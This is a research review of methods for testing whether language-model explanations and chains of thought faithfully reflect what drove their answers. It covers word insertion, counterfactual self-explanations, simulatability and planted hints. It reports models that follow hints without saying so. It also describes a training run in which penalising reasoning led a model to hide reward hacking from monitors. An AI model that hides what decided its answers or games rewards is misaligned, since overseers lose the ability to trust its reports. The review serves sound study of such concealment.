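Erasure scores cannot be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows which words the model used. A tester can create a known answer by training a model on a planted shortcut. For example, the tester could add the invented word "zorvex" to 1,000 training reviews and label them all favourable, whatever their content. The tester would then check that the model relies on the word, using counterfactual edits like UNMASK's. If adding "zorvex" to unfavourable reviews changes the predictions, a faithful explanation method should rank "zorvex" first in those reviews. In a 200-word review,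 a random ranking would do this 0.5% of the time.

The test also needs a second model, trained without the planted link, as a control. If the method highlights "zorvex" for both models, it is reacting to an odd word and not to the model's use of it. Some methods have this kind of fault. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies by Adebayo and colleagues. The first, from 2018, found that some widely used importance scores can be independent of the training data or of the model's parameters. The second, from 2022, questioned explanations based on concepts or on influential training examples.

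A method that finds a planted word may still miss a natural shortcut. The word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues tested with HANS concerns the relation between two sentences, so no single word reveals it. If a method highlights "doctor", "paid" and "actor", the reader cannot tell whether the model worked out who paid whom or only matched the words. The tester also knows which word to look for, while a developer searching for an unknown shortcut has to notice it among other highlighted words. Other studies cited by Atanasova and colleagues showed that developers can manipulate importance scores to hide a classifier's bias on gender or race.

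### Inserting a word

A free-text explanation can use words that are not in the input, so a tester cannot simply erase the explanation's words from the input. Atanasova and colleagues instead insert words that change the model's prediction and check whether the new explanation mentions any of them.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. The researchers then added "blue" before "suit", which changed the answer to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the word "blue".

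The researchers tested four versions of T5, a language model, on e-SNLI and two common-sense datasets. They used a second T5 model to propose insertions and a simpler program to try random adjectives and adverbs. With both methods combined, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 57% to 67% of the examples, depending on the model and dataset. For 31% to 37% of all e-SNLI examples, they found an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. In the other two datasets, the range was 43% to 59%. A longer search would find more insertions, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model use another part of the sentence. The researchers expect this to be rare but did not test it.

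Their second test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same answer. In one example, a model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model now answered "entailment", which contradicts its explanation. In e-SNLI, they could build such pairs for 39% to 45% of the examples, and the answer changed in about a fifth of those. The method depends on explanations that follow set templates, so it does not work for most free text.

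### Weighing the size of the change

An explanation can always pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input, because it then mentions every inserted word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out that a useful explanation must also leave out words that made no difference. They also object to counting only changes in the predicted label. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the prediction, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger.

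They therefore measure the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after the insertion:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_before(y) − p_after(y)|

In one pair, the premise mentions a carriage pulled by four horses and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. "Entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The distance between the two predictions is (0.701 + 0.708) / 2, or about 0.70. The new explanation included the inserted word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

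The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is 0 if a word's influence on the answer is unrelated to whether the explanation mentions it. The table gives results for Llama 2 70B when it wrote its explanation after its answer.

| Dataset | Answer-changing insertions that the explanation omitted | Correlation |
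|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (spotting the implausible sentence) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful by the original test. But they repeat much of the question and mention influential and irrelevant words almost equally often, so the correlation shows that they are the least informative.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a version that does not need the model's probabilities and records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. It gives similar results to the original. This invented example has 100 insertions, 20 of which changed the answer:

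| Style of explanation | Mentions of the 20 influential words | Mentions of the other 80 | Influential words omitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats most of the input | 16 | 64 | 20% | 0 |
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 40% | 0.5 |

The selective explanations omit twice as many influential words but are more useful, because a mention is now evidence that the word mattered.

These tests all look for the exact word, so an explanation that mentions "joyous" in an illogical sentence would pass, and one that uses "happy" instead could fail. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 of their examples by hand and found no such paraphrases, but newer models may reword their inputs more freely.

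### Asking the model for a counterfactual

A user can also ask what would have changed the model's answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. If the user asks what would have led it to predict a low risk, the model might answer that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. The user can check this answer, called a self-generated counterfactual, by giving the model the altered case in a new session.

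A model can easily raise its flip rate, here the share of its own edits that reverse its prediction, by making drastic changes. It could replace any unfavourable review with "I loved every minute" and achieve a flip rate near 100%, but the user would learn nothing about which words in the original mattered. The edit needs to be about as small as possible to show where the prediction changes.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both properties. They used three small artificial datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with 1,600 to 1,936 cases that covered every combination of a few features. By collecting a model's prediction for every case, they could find the smallest change that would really flip each one. They then calculated

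excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case with the other prediction

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 had a flip rate of 100% on all three datasets, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to change a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time.

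When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, they often made edits too small to flip the answer. On the income data, the average flip rate of the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that worked were close to the boundary, with an excess distance of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain this failure, at least for the strongest models. o3 always identified which of four cases was nearest to a given starting point. Inconsistent predictions do not explain it either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. In 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own response to the edited case. It treated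 the classifier as some other system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Whether larger models do better

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and a yes-or-no version of e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, made a minimal edit meant to reverse its prediction and then classified the edited text. Averaged over three prompts, the edits to film reviews reversed the prediction 4% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 89% of the time for the largest. Across all the tests, this flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

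The flip rate levels off as models get larger, which this average doesn't show. On film reviews, it was 90% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 89% for the 70-billion-parameter one, despite about three doublings in size. Much of the trend comes from very small models that could barely do the task.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured closeness, which is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. Their third measure was the share of changes made to words that people had marked as evidence. They used three prompts: one was a plain request, one kept the original classification in the conversation, and one told the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. The table shows averages of their published results.

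| Prompt | Flip rate, all models | Flip rate, Qwen 14B and larger | Closeness | Changes on words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 62% | 90% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Same conversation | 65% | 91% | 0.76 | 43% |
| List the words first | 63% | 84% | 0.80 | 46% |

They conclude that listing the words first makes explanations look better but makes them less faithful. The results for the larger Qwen models support this, since their edits became neater but failed more often. The evidence is weaker for the other models. The average flip rate is slightly higher with this prompt than with the plain request, and the largest Llama did better with it on film reviews (89% against 82%).

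The studies by Mayne and Kalyvas do not conflict, because they measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues state that closeness does not show whether an edit is the smallest that would work. On film reviews, the plain request produced an average closeness of 0.73, so the edits changed about a quarter of a review. *ERASER* gives the average length of these reviews as 774 tokens, so an edit of that size could be much larger than necessary. It is also easier to flip a prediction by editing text than by changing numbers. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" goes well past the point where a review becomes favourable, whereas finding the blood pressure at which a prediction changes requires knowing the model's threshold.

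The findings on size are compatible too. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from greater ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found was below that size. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced the procedure that Kalyvas and colleagues adapted, and found that results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A high flip rate on film reviews is therefore little reason to trust the same model's counterfactuals about patients.

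### Predicting the model's other answers

Explanations should also help people anticipate a model's behaviour. In a simulatability test, a predictor (a person or another model) sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. The predictor does this with and without the explanation. Hase and Potts used a version of this test to train models.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that tests with planted hints become less informative as models stop falling for the hints, whereas every model's answers should change when relevant facts change. Their score is the normalised simulatability gain:

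NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%, so the explanation removed 30% of their errors.

The 7,000 question pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For six of the datasets, each pair described two real cases that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that random insertions can produce. Five language models made the predictions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. Across the datasets, the average NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

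Some of this gain could come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the model that gave the answer. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across all five families, the difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, though roughly nine tenths of the benefit did not require such knowledge.

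In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason for its first choice.

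Some errors in predicting a model's answers are unavoidable because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation and not rely on single runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach the highest possible NSG, 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

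### Whether people benefit

Language models were the only predictors in that study, and people may use explanations less well. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both models and people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, the participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants first predicted without the explanation, so a second look at the question may have contributed to the rise in confidence.

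Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but could mislead when they contained a persuasive, irrelevant detail. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would also rate police officers' work as dangerous.

The same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when the predictor was a weaker model and 15 when it was a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The fact that an explanation helps a language model predict is therefore poor evidence that it will help a person.

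The results also depended on the kind of follow-up question. People gained 6 points on follow-ups that added background facts, but nothing on average on those written by a language model. The stronger of the two models had little room to improve on follow-ups with added facts, because it already predicted many of the answers without an explanation.

An explanation can score high on simulatability, meaning that it helps people predict the model's decisions, without being faithful. Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode but cites income. If richer applicants tend to live in certain postcodes, the false explanation will still help people predict most decisions. It will fail on pairs of applicants with the same income and different postcodes, so the test needs to include such pairs.

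### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with one another. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. In principle, a network could produce answers with one set of parameters and explanations with another, and the two could agree only because training rewarded agreement.

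CC-SHAP estimates how much each input token contributes to a model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the input word "blue" strongly affects the answer but hardly affects the explanation, the score falls, whether or not the explanation contains the word. Each contribution is a Shapley value, an average of how much the output's probability changes when the token is added to different subsets of the other tokens. Trying every subset would take too long, so for a 20-token input the method samples 41 of them.

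Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, but one a step closer to the model's internal processes. It masks parts of the input, so the objection about unnatural text also applies to it. Across 11 open models and five tasks, existing tests gave different results for the same models and data, and CC-SHAP agreed most with the word-insertion test.

The two metrics that Dhaini and colleagues compared may disagree partly because they simply count different shares of the explanations as faithful. One metric averages three checks, and the researchers counted only its top-scoring quarter as faithful. The other involves rewriting the explanation to support a different answer, and it counts the original as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. If the second metric counted three quarters of the explanations as faithful, the two would have to disagree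 on at least half of them, however similar their rankings were.

Siegel and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing that an intervention does reveal something about the model's real reasoning. If inserting a word changes the probabilities, the output depends on that word in that context, and a test can check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test, since one method for finding what a model "knows" from its activations often picked up unrelated features instead.

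The reply is convincing for explanations that name parts of the input. If changing only Velkov's surname changes the answer, the surname mattered, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete, regardless of what happened inside the model. The objection still holds for claims about how the model reached its answer. For example, changing the surname could not test an explanation that the model compared two remembered records before answering.

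## Testing whether written reasoning shows what decided the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may leave out what led the model to reason as it did. Researchers can add something to the question that is likely to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can also alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

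### Planting a hint

The tester asks each question twice, the second time with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is C. The tester then keeps the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one and calculates

mention rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

Suppose a hint changes 80 of 1,000 answers, and the hint appears in the written reasoning for 20 of those 80. The mention rate is 20/80, or 25%. The other 920 questions are left out of the rate because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

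Some of a model's answers change when it answers the same questions again, even without a hint. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 answers would have changed anyway, and a third of those matched the hinted option by chance. Then 20 of the 80 changes would be coincidences, so the model would have no influence from the hint to mention. Among the other 60, the rate of mentioning the hint would be 20/60, or 33%. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by hinting at wrong answers to questions that the model otherwise gets right. It also uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

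Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the models they tested followed suggested answers and patterns in the prompt's examples without mentioning either. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes work by Chen and colleagues that extended the test to models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

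### Twelve open models

Young gave 12 open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, 498 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. As a check, Young also searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three other models judged the cases where the search found nothing.

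| What the hint claims | Changed answers | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mention rate, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
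| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models mention social pressure least often, but this depends on the judge. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate when Claude Sonnet 4 judges the reasoning and the highest under the phrase search. The phrase search counts any reference to what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it.

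The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to position A and added no text. After this change, 186 answers changed to match it, about 3% of the total, which roughly indicates how many matches occur by chance. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were also coincidences, Claude Sonnet 4's mention rate for the other 464 would be about 50%.

The overall mention rate was 69.7%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models, for example, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

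DeepSeek-R1's mention rate in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the studies used different judging criteria, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A mention rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, which may have left little room for an explanation in many final answers.

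### Counting hints that changed nothing

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of its trials.

These percentages count every question with a hint, including those on which the model ignored it. In one case, a tag in the question marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct expansion and explained it without mentioning the tag. If the tag had no effect on the answer, an explanation that leaves it out can be entirely faithful. A more relevant figure is how often the models followed a hint without mentioning it. According to the published counts, they did so in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials without an instruction to report hints.

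When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of the 1,908 trials. Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left it out. But the question implies that there was a hint, and Mehta acknowledges that this may have inflated the figure.

Mehta also told the models to look for hints and report them. They appeared to report hints for 68.2% of questions that contained none. However, Mehta detected these reports with a list of words that includes "hint" and "metadata", so a reply stating that the question contains no hints could count as a false report. With this instruction, accuracy in one experiment fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed a hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, though the two conditions may not have used equally difficult questions.

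### Cues in emails and browsing histories

An assistant that reads a user's files may pick up a preference that the question doesn't state. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns that the user is liberal or conservative from a short summary or from raw material such as emails. This text appears in the user's message or in a tool result.

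Gema and colleagues did not count a mere mention of the preference. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. They combined two rates:

silent adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers match and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

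Every model stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when it had to infer the preference. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference in silent adoption by at most 7 points. The cue's location also made a difference when other models checked the transcripts for tailored answers. Access to the reasoning clearly helped one of these checkers, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the cue was in the user's message.

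The results are weaker evidence of hidden influence. The analysis includes only answers that take a stance, and each scenario appears with a cue for either side. If every answer took one of the two sides, a model that ignored the cues would match them half of the time, and the actual match rates were between 43% and 58%. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had not committed to a side without the cue, but that does not show that the cue determined which side it took, so some of the matches in which the model did not mention the cue may be coincidences.

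### Changing the reasoning

To test whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, which a mention rate does not show, the analyst edits the reasoning and lets the model answer again. Suppose the question is how much a candle shortens if it burns down 2 centimetres an hour from one o'clock to five. The model writes that the candle burns for 4 hours and answers 8 centimetres. The analyst changes the 4 to a 6. An answer of 12 would show that the model used the written step, while an answer of 8 would show that it either ignored the step or corrected it.

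Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. According to Young, they found that the influence of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks. The possible outcomes have different meanings:

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The missing steps contributed | The answer was settled earlier, or the model did the rest without writing it |
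| Insert a mistake | The answer depended on that step | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording mattered, and not only its meaning | The meaning was enough, or the text did not matter |
| Replace the text with dots | The text contributed | The model can reach the answer without it |

An answer can also change by chance or because the edited text reads oddly, so the analyst should repeat each run and include harmless edits for comparison. An unchanged answer to an easy question is not concerning by itself, since the model may not need written reasoning to answer it.

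The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in questions for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning that left out the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in over 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%.

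Zaman and Srivastava count these texts as faithful by the second test, which is true only in the sense that the texts affected the answer. A hint might lead a model to invent a fact in favour of option C, and deleting it might then change the answer. The invented fact would have helped produce the answer without revealing why the model wrote it.

### How models learn to skip their own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic with one written step. An example is

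2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 is −1 and the arithmetic wraps around at 97. A model can compute the answer from that written step or directly from the original problem. If all the examples are correct, both methods give the same answers, so the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the model's answer changed.

Models trained on correct examples used the written step. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, because answering from the step takes one operation, while answering from the problem takes two. When they made the problem harder relative to the step, the models kept using the step even when more of the training examples had errors in it.

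Errors in the training data can reverse this preference. In one experiment, researchers corrupted a number in 1% of the problems and 10% of the written steps but left the final answers correct. A model that relies on the step can then be right about 90% of the time, compared with about 99% for one that relies on the problem. During training, the model first learned the format, then used the written step, and later became uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed. By the end, it still wrote a step but ignored it when giving the answer.

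With less corruption, the models continued to use the step, and the change was abrupt once the errors passed a certain level. The researchers suggest that long training on flawed examples of reasoning could have a similar effect on language models. Their models had only three layers and learned by predicting the next token, so the results may not apply to large models trained by reinforcement learning.

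They also examined shortcuts, using problems such as (a − b) × c in arithmetic that wraps around at 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the first step gives. They conclude that such shortcuts encourage a model to skip the step, but their evidence for this is weaker because the paper's text and figure caption contradict each other. The text reports that changing the step left the answer the same less often on the shortcut problems, which by their own definition would mean more faithful reasoning, while the caption describes the opposite.

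The measure is also unsuitable for these problems, because an unchanged answer would not show that the model had skipped anything. In the shortcut set, c is 0, 2 or 19. When c is 0, replacing the first step never changes the correct answer, and when c is 19, it leaves the answer unchanged half of the time. If the three values were equally common, a model that always used the written step would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems, compared with about 8% of all problems.

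### Comparing the reasoning with activations

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method for judging whether written reasoning is faithful using the model's activations. VERITAS translates the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. It then finds the words that best distinguish faithful from unfaithful texts, using pairs of texts about the same question. A simple classifier judges new texts by the strength of those words at each layer and stage of the reasoning, and by how that strength changes.

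The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful texts and accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with activations from a Qwen model and 0.737 with activations from a Llama model. The best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644. Results on biomedical questions were much lower, at 0.62 to 0.64.

Most of these activations do not come from the model that wrote the reasoning. The researchers fed the two small models texts from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The activations show how a small model processes the finished text but cannot show what happened inside Gemini as it chose an answer.

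VERITAS did best on BonaFide, a set of answers that followed planted hints, scoring 0.852 and 0.884. In BonaFide, a text counts as faithful if it admits to relying on the hint, which a careful reader could tell from the text alone. The words most associated with faithful texts included "text", "provided" and "statement", which might simply reflect references to the hint. VERITAS may be useful for sorting large numbers of texts, but testing its central idea directly would require activations recorded while the original model was reasoning.

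### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by training on it. Models sometimes learn reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly), for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work. If the training also penalises reasoning that mentions the trick, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the trick or by keeping it but not mentioning it.

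Google observed the effect in a small training run in which a penalty for such tricks had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the effect as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

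Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the number grew by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and not mentioned about 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 80 of them mentioned and 46 not. The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, but anyone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Even without a penalty, a model may not mention its shortcuts. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints, the reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

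### Omissions, falsehoods and ordinary questions

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning is not a sufficient explanation without further checks, but supports its use for communication and monitoring. Replying to an earlier version of this argument, Zaman and Srivastava object that most of the evidence comes from planted hints, and that reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced a model. They also warn that developers might train models to mention hints without making the rest of the reasoning more accurate, which is a risk for methods like Hase and Potts's.

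To test their view, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. With n responses that follow the hint, c of which mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and the professor hint, it approached 90% with 16 responses. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks extra responses made little difference.

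This shows that the Gemma model can mention the hint, but not that leaving it out, as the model usually does, is harmless. A model that mentioned a hint in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, but a user normally reads only one.

The distinction between an omission and a falsehood also matters less when the hint is wrong. Every hint in Young's study pointed to an incorrect option. Reasoning that argues for such an option without citing the hint must contain a false claim or a gap in the argument, even if the model would have made some of the same mistakes without the hint. The distinction matters more for questions of opinion like those Gema and colleagues used, where a model can give sound arguments for the side the user prefers and leave out only why it chose that side.

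The hints are artificial, and the kind of hint affects how often a model mentions it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most planted-hint tests use misleading hints, so they may overstate how often a model mentions ordinary help, such as a correct answer left in a document.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Arcuschin and colleagues reported it on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Young summarises their finding as "frequently unfaithful", which is a stronger claim than their title makes. In another example, Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma, and the model abandoned its stated principle when the men and women swapped places.

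An analyst can look for such cases by asking a question in both directions, such as whether Velkov was born before a colleague and whether the colleague was born before Velkov. If the model answers yes both times and supports each answer with dates, at least one of its arguments is wrong. The contradiction alone doesn't show why the model gave both answers. It might have a habit of answering yes, for example, or it might have guessed different dates each time. To find out, the analyst would have to change one possible cause at a time, as tests with a planted hint do.
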